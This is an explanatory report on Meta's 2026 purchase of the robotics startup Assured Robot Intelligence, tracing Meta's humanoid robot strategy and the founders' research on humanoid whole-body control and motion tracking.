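# The Assured Robot Intelligence team's role in Meta's humanoid robotics work

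## Meta's humanoid robot plans before ARI, February 2025 to April 2026

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was a San Diego startup that developed AI models for robots. Meta completed its purchase of ARI on 1 May 2026 and put the team into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), its AI organisation, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). Meta already had a group working on a humanoid robot, Meta Robotics Studio, but the ARI team did not join it. The ARI team's role is easier to understand in light of how Meta had divided the work of making a robot since early 2025, and which part its executives thought was holding them back.

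### Taking a glass from a shelf

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with legs, a torso, arms and some sort of hands. In a kitchen, it might have to take a full glass of water down from a shelf.

The robot first needs to sense the glass and its own body. Cameras locate the glass, joint sensors measure how far each knee and elbow has bent, and fingertip pressure sensors, on robots that have them, measure contact. A learned function called a policy turns these readings into the next movement commands, such as closing the thumb slightly or turning the shoulder a degree. The policy runs many times a second, so each command takes account of what the last one did. "Learned" means that engineers adjusted a neural network, over many examples or practice attempts, until its commands worked, instead of writing a rule for every kind of glass.

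The robot also has to keep its balance. Reaching forward shifts the arm's weight forward, and the glass adds more, so the legs and torso have to shift to keep the robot upright. Whole-body control means controlling the legs, torso, arms and sometimes hands together so that the robot stays balanced while it works. Gripping the glass is a separate difficulty. The robot has to hold it firmly enough that it doesn't slip but not so hard that it breaks, and keep its wrist level all the way down so the water doesn't spill. Roboticists call this kind of handling, with fingers and controlled force, dexterous manipulation.

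A policy also needs training data. One source is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, often to record demonstrations. This data fits the robot exactly, but each hour of it takes at least an hour of a person's time. Developers can also record people doing chores without a robot, or let a simulated robot practise. Running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and it fails when the simulated physics differs too much from real physics.

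A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that developers intend to use for many robot tasks instead of having one model for glasses and another for laundry. Physical AI is any AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine.

### A new team in Reality Labs

Bloomberg first reported on 14 February 2025 that Meta was forming a humanoid robot team inside Reality Labs, the hardware division that makes Quest headsets and Ray-Ban smart glasses. The report, which The Edge Malaysia ran in full as *Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025), cited people with knowledge of the project. The team would build its own humanoid hardware and start with household chores. Humanoids at the time were not yet useful enough to fold clothes, carry a glass of water or put dishes in a rack.

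Meta confirmed the team to its employees the same day, in a memo from Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer. In *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots*, Paul and Varghese (2025) reported for Reuters that he described a robotics product group that would work on "consumer humanoid robots with a goal of maximising Llama's platform capabilities". Llama was Meta's main family of AI models, so the plan tied the robot to Meta's AI from the first day, months before MSL existed.

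Bosworth wrote in the memo that Reality Labs had already built much of the technology a humanoid needs, including hand tracking, low-bandwidth computing and always-on sensors. According to The Edge Malaysia, Meta's executives thought existing robot companies had made progress on hardware, and that Meta could contribute its AI and the data it collected from augmented and virtual reality devices. They did not expect the work to be easy. A robot in a living room is less dangerous than a car at 50 miles per hour, but city streets are fairly standard and every home has a different layout. One person with knowledge of the project thought humanoids were a couple of years from wide availability, and that it might take years before other companies could build on Meta's platform.

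Meta hired Marc Whitten as vice president of robotics to lead the group. He reported to Bosworth and could hire around 100 engineers in 2025. Whitten had resigned earlier that month as chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. His background was more in consumer devices than in robotics research. Before Cruise, GeekWire noted, he had been a founding engineer on Microsoft's Xbox team, run Amazon's entertainment devices division and served as chief technology officer of the game software company Unity.

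Sangbae Kim, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the project its research standing. He became a robotics architect at Meta in March 2025, according to The Org's *Sangbae Kim*. Others followed him, and his laboratory, the MIT Biomimetic Robotics Lab, lists two former members as now at Meta. Bosworth also talked Jinsong Yu out of retiring. Yu had designed the software architecture for Meta's Orion glasses prototype. Ning Li, a Meta employee of 15 years, took charge of robotics engineering.

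The February reports do not use the name Meta Robotics Studio. The name appears that summer in Meta's recruiting, such as a June opening for a research engineer listed on The Muse's *Robotics ML/CV Research Scientist, Reality Labs Research*. In September, Meta confirmed that Jian Zhang, Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics, had joined the studio, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Briefly's *Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics heads to Meta*.

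It is unclear how much money Meta put into humanoid robots. Bloomberg mentioned $65 billion of planned spending for 2025, but that figure included AI infrastructure and other products, and no one gave a separate figure for robots.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced MSL in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. MSL combined Meta's foundation model teams, its AI product teams and the long-standing Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, co-founder and former chief executive of the data company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg said the goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

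Robots do not appear in the memo. Zuckerberg named eleven new researchers and listed each one's past work, nearly all of it on language models, reasoning, voice and image generation. The closest to robotics was Pei Sun's work on perception models for Waymo's self-driving cars.

The American Bazaar reported that in August Alexandr Wang reorganised MSL into four parts: TBD Lab, FAIR, Products and Applied Research, and an infrastructure team. TBD Lab, which he led, was responsible for the large language models, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*. None of the four was a robotics division.

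MSL did have roboticists in FAIR, which had been publishing robotics papers before the humanoid project began and in August 2025 was advertising for a research engineer to work on world models for robots. Reality Labs Research, a separate group, also advertised for a scientist to advance robot foundation models and develop "robust autonomous robot policies for dexterous manipulation". By the end of 2025, at least three groups at Meta were involved in robot AI, but only Robotics Studio was responsible for producing a robot.

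### Bosworth's bottleneck argument

Bosworth first explained the strategy at length in an interview that September. Heath (2025), in *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'*, describes him picking up Heath's glass of water from the table to make his point. (The "AR-size" comparison is Bosworth's own, with augmented reality; Heath took it to mean billions of dollars.)

Bosworth said robots could already stand, run and do flips "because the ground is a super stable thing". A glass is less predictable because it may be heavy or light, wet or dry, full or empty, and it moves when something touches it. He said a robot that reached for Heath's glass would probably "immediately crush it or spill all the water".

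Later work supports the first half of this claim. *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* (Lindahl, 2025) describes BFM-Zero, a control system from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta. When someone shoves a humanoid running it, the robot takes a few steps, regains its balance and returns to standing. It can also practise boxing, dribble a ball and dance. This whole-body control is impressive, but none of it requires a careful grip. Bosworth's division is still a little too clean, because the robot at the shelf has to balance and grip at the same time, and each disturbs the other.

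Bosworth said that hardware is hard too, but that software is what holds robots back. He did not think a robot needs an elaborate hand. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has a very dexterous one. Bosworth said "two thumbs would be nice" but doubted that anyone needs 23 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) in a hand.

Bosworth's next example somewhat weakens his argument. People can fish a set of keys out of a jeans pocket by feel, but he told Heath that for a humanoid the "sensor loop doesn't exist". This loop is the cycle of touching, adjusting and touching again. Software can do the adjusting, but touch requires sensors in the fingers, so part of what is missing seems to be hardware. Meta's hiring was consistent with this. Its June job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Robotics Systems* (2025), sought people in robotics hardware and system software as well as machine perception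 and AI.

Bosworth also argued that robotics lacks the data that language models had. Those models learned from text that people had already put online, but nobody has a comparable store of recordings of what fingers sense and do as they close around keys, so "you have to build that data set", he said. Paul and Varghese had made the related point in February that the advances behind chatbots had not necessarily helped machines understand the physical world.

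Bosworth concluded that a robot maker needs a serious AI lab. "We wouldn't be doing this if we didn't have the lab," he said, referring to MSL, the organisation under Alexandr Wang. The robotics team was already more than four months old when Zuckerberg created MSL, so the statement cannot be literally true. The likelier reading is that Meta always expected its AI side to supply the models, which meant Llama in February and MSL by September.

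The weakest assumption is that a lab strong in language models will also be strong in robotic manipulation. If the data for touch does not exist and the methods do not carry over, much of what MSL's star recruits knew would be of limited use in robotics, and Meta would need people who had spent years on robot learning. That conclusion follows fairly directly from Bosworth's premises, though he did not draw it in the interview, and it helps explain why Meta would buy a startup like ARI.

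### The doubt about Tesla

When Heath asked about Elon Musk's approach to Optimus, Bosworth said Tesla's reasoning on self-driving cars was that humans drive by sight, so cameras and enough data should work without laser sensors. He could see how that worked for cars, because they were getting enough data. For humanoids, he said, "I can't figure out how they're going to get robotic data." Customers drive Tesla's cars every day, but no similar fleet of humanoids was out in the world doing the dishes.

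The best reply is that the data need not come from robots. Ashish Kumar, who led the AI team for Optimus, made this point in passing in a post about leaving Tesla, a week before Heath's article appeared. He wrote that the team had been "scaling dexterity by learning from videos", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Optimus AI Lead Departs for Meta* (2025). If a robot can learn from footage of people using their hands, the supply of training data is enormous, and Tesla does not need a fleet of robots to start with.

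This answers Bosworth's question about where data could come from, but leaves open whether it is the right data. A video of someone lifting a glass shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and the pressure determines whether the glass breaks. Kumar's post gave no results on this question.

Meta was closer to Tesla's position than Bosworth suggested. Kumar was leaving to become a research scientist at Meta. In February, Meta's executives had listed data from headsets and glasses among the company's advantages, and much of that data is about people, not robots. ARI also leaned toward human data. When Meta bought the company, its co-founder Xiaolong Wang wrote that a robot should learn directly from human experience and not just from teleoperation, The Decoder reported. By the spring of 2026, the disagreement was over which recordings of people are good enough and how much robot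 data a developer has to add to them.

### A world model for hands

As of September 2025, Meta's own approach to the data shortage was a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action. Given a view of a robot hand around a glass and the command to close the fingers by five millimetres, the model should predict whether the glass stays put, tilts or cracks.

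A good world model would be useful in two ways. A policy could practise in its predictions, failing thousands of times without breaking anything, before engineers moved it to a real robot. Or the robot could use the model to predict the results of several possible movements and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Bosworth seems to have had the first use in mind. He told Heath that MSL and the robotics group were working together on a world model that could "do the software simulation required to animate a dexterous hand".

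Researchers outside Meta's robot team shared the idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had often spoken of building a world model with spatial awareness. Yann LeCun, Meta's top AI scientist when the robotics group began, had long argued that language models are limited and that AI needs new kinds of models to understand physical space.

A world model still needs data. To predict what happens when rubber fingertips touch wet glass, it has to learn from recordings of that contact or from a simulator that is already accurate. It can help a policy learn much more from a small amount of such data. But if its predictions are slightly off, the policy will learn to handle glasses that behave slightly differently from real ones, so the sim-to-real problem remains.

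### Software for other companies' robots

Meta mainly hoped to provide AI, sensors and software for other companies' humanoids, rather than manufacture robots itself. In February 2025, Bloomberg's sources compared this plan to the phone industry, where Google supplies phone makers with the Android operating system and Qualcomm supplies them with chips. Meta had begun discussing the plan with the robot makers Unitree Robotics and Figure AI, and did not intend, at least at first, to put its own brand on a robot.

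In September, Bosworth told Heath, "I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers." He said any company could use Meta's software "as long as your robot meets these specs".

The condition about specs matters because a policy, unlike most phone apps, depends on the physical build of the device it runs on. It sends commands to particular joints, and if another company's robot has longer arms, weaker motors or one finger fewer, the same commands produce a different movement. So Meta would have to either hold robot makers to a narrow design or train models that adapt to many bodies. Bosworth's remark points to the first, which would restrict robot makers more than Android restricts phone makers. He also said in the interview that Meta was still considering which chips the platform should run on, with Nvidia and Qualcomm among the companies competing to supply them.

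Meta still had to build a robot to license its software, because prototypes were key to testing before it released any platform, according to Bloomberg's sources. By September, engineers were working on a prototype known inside the company as "Metabot". The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push* reported that Meta had built a later prototype, called Max, with the Chinese company Fourier. Meta also planned safety tools for hazards such as a hand getting caught in a robot's moving parts or a robot losing power halfway through a task.

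A Meta-branded robot remained possible, however. Bosworth's February memo mentioned consumer robots, and Bloomberg's sources said Meta might consider its own brand later. When the ARI deal closed, the platform plan was still the usual account of Meta's strategy. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) described Meta as building its own hardware while aiming to be an "enabling layer" for the industry.

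### Where Robotics Studio sat

News accounts of the ARI deal differ on whether the Meta Robotics Studio is part of MSL, which matters for the ARI team's role. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) states that MSL "includes the Meta Robotics Studio". Bloomberg and Quartz wrote that the ARI team would join MSL and work with the studio. This could mean that MSL and the studio are separate, but two teams inside one division can also work together.

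Bosworth's memo set up the robotics group within Reality Labs, and Whitten reported to Bosworth. Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth* lists him as both head of that division and chief technology officer. Zuckerberg did not include the group when he listed the parts of MSL, and it was not one of the four groups into which Alexandr Wang divided MSL in August. In September, Bosworth described MSL and the robotics group as collaborators.

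The robotics team was still part of Reality Labs in the autumn. Li-Chen Miller, who had led Meta's smart glasses portfolio, became the first product manager of "Reality Labs' new Robotics group", according to a Business Insider report excerpted in Briefly's *Meta taps a new leader as it gets serious about robotics*. Meta had about 40 robotics jobs open at the time. Chang and Hsiao also place the team in Reality Labs in *Meta Platforms accelerates robotics efforts with leadership changes and expanded hiring*, and describe MSL as supporting it with world models.

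This group is almost certainly Meta Robotics Studio, although the early reports do not use that name. In a 2026 job advertisement, *VP Robotics*, Meta assigns leadership of the studio to its vice president of robotics, the title Whitten received in February 2025. The advertisement also asks for partnerships "across MSL, TBD, Reality Labs Research" and other departments, which suggests that the studio is not part of MSL, although the list also names TBD Lab separately and that lab is part of MSL.

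SiliconANGLE cites no source for its version, and most of the evidence is against it. Whether the studio was still in Reality Labs on the day of the deal is slightly less certain. The last reports to place it there date from November 2025, and in January 2026 Meta began cutting more than 1,000 of the division's roughly 15,000 jobs to move money from virtual reality to AI wearables and phone features, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026).

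MSL released its first large language model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The ARI team joined MSL, under Alexandr Wang, a few weeks later, but a studio that had developed under Bosworth remained responsible for the robot itself.

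## How a humanoid learns to control its whole body: the founders' research, 2024 to 2026

Bosworth treated balance as the part of the problem that roboticists had largely solved, and two of ARI's founders had helped to solve it. Xiaolong Wang, who leads a research group at the University of California San Diego, and Xuxin Cheng published a series of papers in 2024 and 2025 on humanoids that walk, dance, crouch and reach. ARI has published no account of its own technology, so these university papers are the best public guide to what its founders knew about whole-body control when Meta bought the company.

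### Why balance is hard

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid can only push against the ground through its feet. When a foot lifts, the robot loses the supporting force from that foot. When the foot lands, the force returns within milliseconds, and its size depends on how the foot hits the floor. Commands that work while the robot has both feet down can therefore make it fall when one is lifted.

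The number of joints makes this worse. The humanoids in these papers have between 19 and 29 motorised joints, not counting fingers, and the controller has to choose a command for each one many times a second. Few of those choices are independent. If a 50 kg robot moves a 4 kg arm forward by 30 cm, the centre of mass of its whole body moves forward by 4 × 30 / 50 = 2.4 cm. That is a noticeable share of how far it can shift before the robot tips over its toes. A fast swing also twists the torso the other way.

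Engineers used to write equations for the robot's physics and solve them as it moved. This requires an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, and a lot of computation for a body with this many joints. Most recent work trains a policy instead.

### From a person's movements to a robot's

The usual method starts with motion capture, in which cameras or body-worn sensors record the position of a performer's limbs many times a second. Computer graphics researchers had already built large libraries of these recordings. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a whole-body controller from the chipmaker Nvidia, explains that the recordings spare engineers from designing a new scoring rule for each skill. A rule for walking is little help with dancing or getting up off the floor, but a recording supplies a target pose for every frame, so one rule that scores how closely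 the robot matches the recording covers all of these skills.

The next step, retargeting, converts the person's movements into angles for the robot's joints. The fit is never exact, since one standard digital model of the human body has 69 degrees of freedom and the Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, has 19. The H1's shoulder has three motors at right angles, which can reproduce most of what a human shoulder does. Its elbow has one motor, so the software keeps only the part of the movement that this motor can make. Developers also throw out clips of people climbing stairs or sitting on chairs, because the simulated robot would have no stairs or chair under it.

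The policy then learns to copy the recordings through reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, usually with thousands of simulated robots at once. The robots fall over at first, but each attempt earns a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's neural network to make high-scoring commands more likely.

In most of this work the policy does not set motor forces directly. It chooses a target angle for each joint, perhaps 50 times a second, and a simple formula turns the target into torque, or twisting force:

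torque = kp × (q_target − q) − kd × q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, q_target is the angle the policy outputs, and q̇ is the speed at which the joint is turning. kp works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and kd works like the damper that keeps a door from slamming. Suppose kp is 100, kd is 2, and the joint is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second. The spring term gives 100 × 0.1 = 10 newton metres, the damping term subtracts 2 × 1 = 2, and the motor applies 8. If the joint were moving away from its target at the same speed, the damping term would add 2 and the motor would apply 12.

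A joint holding still against a load therefore never quite reaches its target. With kp = 100, a steady 8 newton metres requires a gap of 0.08 radians, so the policy has to learn to set targets beyond the intended position. For the same reason, a stiff joint follows a recorded motion closely but pushes back hard when someone bumps into it.

A typical reward for copying the recording is:

reward = exp(−α × ‖error‖²)

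The error is the difference between the robot's pose and the recorded one, and α sets how strict the scoring is. A perfect copy scores 1. With α = 5, a squared error of 0.1 scores exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and a squared error of 0.4 scores exp(−2), or about 0.14. The score never drops below zero, so one badly placed limb cannot cancel what the rest of the body earned. But the curve is nearly flat far from the target. At a squared error of 2, the reward is about 0.00005 and a slight improvement barely changes it, so a policy that is very wrong gets almost no guidance. The San Diego papers use the size of the error without squaring it, but the curve has a similar effect. Developers add up several such terms, for joint angles, limb positions and speed, and subtract penalties for jerky movements or stumbling.

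A policy trained in only one version of simulated physics will learn to exploit that simulation's errors, so developers randomise the physics. They vary the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors, and give the simulated robots random pushes. If the policy works under all of these variations, it should also work on the real robot, whose physics is effectively one more variation. Developers then test this sim-to-real transfer by running the policy on the real robot, often without further training.

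By 2026 this method was standard enough for researchers to study what each part contributed. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) built an open-source version for the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid than the H1, and varied the method's components one at a time. Some choices clearly affected how well the robot followed a recording, while others mainly affected how hard the motors worked, how complicated the training was or how well the robot handled physical contact.

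### Expressive Whole-Body Control: copying with the arms only

Xiaolong Wang introduced the group's first paper on whole-body humanoid control in a post on X in February 2024. Wang asked readers to think about humanoids "outside carrying the box" and imagine one that comes out of the door, meets people and dances. Xuxin Cheng and Yandong Ji were the paper's joint first authors.

In *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a control policy called ExBody for the H1, a humanoid robot about 1.8 m tall and weighing 51.5 kg. They used 780 motion-capture clips totalling 3.7 hours, about two-thirds of it walking. Their main idea was to have only the upper body, through nine joints, imitate the recordings. The legs follow a command for the body's speed, direction, tilt and height, with no set pattern of steps. An operator can steer the robot with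 a joystick while its arms wave or direct traffic.

The reward reflects these priorities. At each step the policy can earn up to 6 points for moving at the right speed, 3 for matching the arm and torso angles and 2 for putting the shoulders, elbows and hands in the right places. A robot that stopped walking to perfect an arm movement would therefore score lower overall.

In simulation, ExBody's runs lasted 27% longer on average than those of a version that also had to copy the recorded leg movements. More surprisingly, ExBody also scored higher for placing the tracked body parts, 660 against 397, so it seems to have copied the arms better because its legs were free to keep it upright. The full-body version often took several hurried steps where the person in the recording had taken one.

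In one failed version, every simulated robot started from the same default pose, and the policy learned to fall over immediately because falling ended the run and stopped the penalties. Its runs lasted 0.23 on the paper's scale, compared with 16.87 for ExBody, whose simulated robots started from poses in the recordings. In another failed version, the researchers trained with random movement commands instead of commands from the recordings, and the policy knelt down and stayed there, which was very stable but forfeited the points for walking. The human recordings therefore helped the policy learn to move, as well as adding style. Many clips begin with someone standing still who gradually starts to walk, which is a sensible order for learning.

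On the real H1, the policy shook hands, hugged and danced with people, and walked on grass, gravel and wood chips. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a version that used an adversarial motion prior, a second network that rewards movement resembling the recordings. Across 14 motions, the body's average tilt was 0.051 for ExBody and 0.087 for the version with the prior, which walked with straighter legs and tended to stumble. The evidence is fairly thin because each figure comes from a 10-second test and measures how upright the robot stayed, not how well it copied the motion.

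ExBody cannot reproduce a dance step because its legs do not follow the recording. Any separation of arms from legs also limits how expressively a robot can walk. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a distinctive walk changes the timing of the feet, the lean of the trunk and the swing of the arms together, so expression cannot be added to the upper body alone.

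### ExBody2: bringing the legs back

The group addressed this ten months later in *ExBody2* (Ji, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which controlled 23 of the G1's joints and had the whole body follow the recording. Xuxin Cheng, previously the lead author, was now an adviser equally with Xiaolong Wang. Cheng and colleagues had found that copying the legs made the robot perform worse, so *ExBody2* also had to change another part of the method.

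Some earlier systems gave the robot a target position in the room for each part of its body. If the robot falls half a step behind, every target moves out of reach and the errors accumulate. ExBody2 instead sets the targets relative to the robot's own body and handles its movement across the room separately, by matching the speed of the person it is imitating. The robot may finish a dance some distance from where the person did, but it can still get the steps right.

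The training also used the robot's true speed and the friction of the floor, which are available in the simulator but which the real robot cannot measure directly. Ji and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy with this information. A "student" policy without it then controlled the simulated robot and was trained to match the commands the teacher would have given in each situation. The student could estimate its speed from the last ten readings of its joint and tilt sensors. When the researchers removed this history, the error in speed rose from 0.29 to 0.42 metres per second.

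The largest improvement came from discarding data. Ji and colleagues trained a first policy on all of Carnegie Mellon's motion-capture library, removed the clips that the robot's legs followed worst, and continued training on the rest. The table gives the average joint error in radians, where 0.1 is a little under 6 degrees.

| Method | Simulation, all joints | Real G1, all joints | Real G1, lower body |
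|---|---|---|---|
| ExBody | 0.202 | 0.218 | 0.324 |
| ExBody, copying the legs too | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| OmniH2O, rebuilt by Ji and colleagues | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| ExBody2 without the filter | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| ExBody2 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.105 |

The top row overstates ExBody2's improvement, because the original ExBody was not designed to copy leg movements. Compared with the version that was, ExBody2 reduced the error on the real robot by 27%, and the filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of that reduction.

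A separate experiment supported this. A policy trained on 250 hand-picked motions had a joint error of 0.115 across the full library, compared with 0.129 for a policy trained on all 1,919 sequences in it. The full library includes somersaults and rolling on the ground, which the G1 could not do, and trying to learn them made the policy worse at the motions the robot could do. But variety still mattered, since a policy trained on 50 mostly static motions had the highest error, 0.134.

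Ji and colleagues reduced the error further by fine-tuning the policy on one kind of movement, such as dancing. On their hardest group of motions, the joint error fell from 0.118 to 0.105. However, the robot could not switch smoothly between these specialized policies in the middle of a performance.

### AMO: bending and reaching

A policy that copies people can learn only the movements in its recordings. These were mostly walking, turning and gesturing, and few showed people picking things up off the floor. ExBody2's torso could move enough for dances such as the cha-cha, but too little for chores such as unloading a dishwasher. In the group's tests, it could bend forward about 27 degrees on command and could hardly turn or lean sideways.

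Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this in *AMO*, using a 29-joint G1. Xuxin Cheng was one of three equal first authors, with Jialong Li and Tianshu Huang. They kept human recordings for the arms but paired them with random torso positions. For each pair, a trajectory optimiser, a program that solves the older kind of physics equations, calculated leg angles that would keep the robot balanced. The optimiser is too slow to run while the robot is moving, so a small neural network learned to reproduce its answers. A reinforcement learning policy then controlled the legs and waist, guided by those answers.

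With AMO, the G1 could bend its upper body forward by 90 degrees, turn it about 90 degrees either way and lean it about 27 degrees to each side. The waist motor can bend it only 30 degrees, so the hips and legs provided the rest of the movement. To lean sideways, the robot bent one knee slightly and tilted its pelvis. Without the optimiser's guidance, the same training produced a robot that barely responded to commands to crouch. Its height error when standing was 11.7 cm, compared with 1.5 cm for AMO. The policy also worked at a body height of 40 cm, although it had been trained only on heights between 50 and 80 cm.

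The researchers then tested the robot on chores. An operator in a virtual reality headset teleoperated the robot to record 50 demonstrations of each task, and a second network learned to issue the commands from camera images. With its best settings, the robot picked up a paper bag in 8 of 10 attempts, carried it in 8 of 10 and put it down in 9 of 10. Li and colleagues call this "near-perfect", which is generous because, if the stages are independent, the robot would complete the whole task a bit less than 60% of the time. In another task, it picked up a bottle in 7 of 10 attempts and threw it away in 10 of 10.

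AMO gained its reach by again controlling the upper and lower body separately. The legs adjust for the arms, but the arms don't help with balance the way a person's do during a slip. The optimiser also assumed that both feet were on the ground, so the robot could still walk, but the examples used to guide it included no walking.

Meta, Amazon and Qualcomm supported the AMO work with gifts. Meta therefore had at least a funding connection to the group a year before the deal, but such gifts are common in university AI research and do not show that Meta was planning a purchase.

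### How far others had moved ahead by 2026

A few weeks after AMO, the same group released GMT, a general motion tracker whose authors again included Xuxin Cheng and Xiaolong Wang. GMT divides the work among several "expert" sub-networks suited to different kinds of movement. Other laboratories adopted it as a baseline, so it is the best measure of how the founders' work compares with later research.

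The main change since then has been scale. ExBody learned from 3.7 hours of motion, while Luo and colleagues at Nvidia trained SONIC on 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames, using 128 graphics processors for a week. They tested SONIC on a real G1 with 124 varied motions, one attempt each, and it completed 123. In simulation, on kinds of motion absent from its training data, it succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for BeyondMimic and 61.6% for Any2Track, two other recent trackers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the other systems learned from different and smaller datasets, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of data. Data seems to matter more than network size, since their smallest network, with 1.2 million parameters, succeeded 98.0% of the time on a similar test, and one 35 times larger reached 99.6%.

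Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Humanoid-GPT on 2 billion frames, using the transformer design that language models use. The count includes speeded-up and slowed-down copies, which made the dataset about five times bigger. GMT, the founders' 2025 policy, had learned from 6 million frames. Qi and colleagues ran both policies on the same model of robot, performing four dances that were not in Humanoid-GPT's training data. Humanoid-GPT's joint error was 2% to 14% lower, depending on the dance. More than 300 times as much data therefore produced a real but modest improvement, at least on dances. In simulation, the improvements also got smaller as the dataset grew towards 2 billion frames.

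These results probably don't contradict ExBody2, even though 250 motions worked better than 1,919 in that study. Both of the larger projects also removed motions that the robot could not perform, which cut the Nvidia group's data from about 700 hours to 611. Ji and colleagues were right that impossible examples do harm, but their experiment did not test the effect of adding hundreds of times more possible ones.

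Robots had also become very athletic by the summer of 2026. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, and another cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump, according to Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026). Days later, a robot called Tiangong ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *China’s humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026). However, a sprint involves only a single motion on a flat track, with nothing to carry.

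Work on less controlled conditions is more relevant to a household robot. In November the centre that built Tiangong released Hi-WBC, a control model that adapts human motions to suit the load and the ground. 赵 (2026), in *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型*, a Beijing Daily report, describes several robots tidying a meeting room in one continuous take, moving chairs, carrying rubbish bags and squatting to pick up paper. The robots estimate the weight of a load from the current in their joint motors, without extra force sensors. The report gives no success rates, and it says that most humanoids remained in laboratories and exhibitions, that policies became much less stable under real loads and on uneven ground, and that widespread use in homes was still some way off.

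Work on safety around people was also unfinished. *Compliant GMT* (2026) says that general trackers are trained to be stiff, so they can behave unexpectedly and unsafely when disturbed. It adds a module that lets the whole body give way under force while the robot keeps following the motion. Most of the results above come from the G1, which is about 1.3 m tall, and *MoViC* (2026) still calls human-like control of full-sized humanoids challenging.

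Two papers from 2026 bear directly on Meta's hope of supplying software for other companies' robots. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* presents a single policy that runs on humanoids with different proportions and numbers of joints, without retraining for each. *X-WBC* has a similar aim but uses a shared framework with separate components for each robot. If this work continues to improve, Meta would not need to limit its partners to one narrow design. However, the single policy works only because every robot accepts the same fairly simple set of commands.

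ExBody and ExBody2 are now obsolete as working controllers, and larger systems have surpassed GMT, but later systems still use their approach. *ω-0* (2026) includes ExBody2 among the early works that made motion tracking with reinforcement learning the standard method, and Luo and colleagues list GMT among the systems whose general formulation they followed. AMO is harder to compare with newer trackers, because papers on those trackers mostly report how well the robot copies people, while AMO was designed to reach positions that people in the recordings rarely took.

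This makes balance a weak explanation for Meta's purchase of ARI. By May 2026 Meta had already worked with Carnegie Mellon on BFM-Zero, a capable whole-body controller, and much of the motion data behind SONIC was public, so Meta did not need to buy a company to get a robot that could stay on its feet. The founders' experience would still be useful to a team building a humanoid, particularly their work on AMO, which tried to make the robot balance in ways that help it use its hands.

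### What a motion tracker cannot do

A tracker follows a motion that something else has chosen. If the reference motion reaches for a shelf, the tracker makes the robot reach too, but it has no information about a glass there. *HITCH* (2026) explicitly separates choosing a motion from following it. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses what each part of the body should do, a planner turns those choices into a full-body motion, and the tracker carries it out.

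Nvidia's results give a sense of how much harder the choosing is. Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movement. The tracker had completed 99% of its motions on the real robot. With the other model in charge, the robot put an apple on a plate in 90% of attempts, and in 60% it managed to pick up a drinks can, walk to a bin, open the lid by stepping on the pedal and throw the can in. The form of the commands mattered enormously. When the model had to specify explicit body poses instead of a compact code that SONIC had learned, success on the can task fell from 60% to zero. (There were only ten attempts at this task, so the exact percentages mean little.)

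Good balance doesn't make a robot skilled with its hands either, partly because of the usual training method. Cheng and colleagues left out recordings of people handling heavy objects, and Qi and colleagues removed clips that involved explicit interaction with objects. Nvidia's data includes thousands of clips of people using tools and props, but its tracking reward measures only body movement. The tests are also lenient. Under SONIC's success measure, a motion fails when the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot is more than 25 cm off. Its average error on the real robot was far smaller, about 2.6 cm, but 5.4 cm for the feet.

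An error of two or three centimetres hardly shows in a dance, but it can make a hand closing around a full glass knock it off the shelf. Motion capture, like video, also doesn't record how hard a person squeezes.

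## Learning from people and from a robot's own attempts: the founders' research, 2015 to 2026

ARI's founders had taken two approaches to teaching robots to use their hands. Xiaolong Wang's group in San Diego built a system for operating robots remotely, then began training robots on recordings of people. Lerrel Pinto, another founder, ran a robotics group at New York University and had started a decade earlier with a robot that learned to grasp by trial and error. Both lines of work bear on Wang's claim, made at the time of the Meta deal, that robots should learn from human experience and not just from teleoperation.

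### What a day of recording produces

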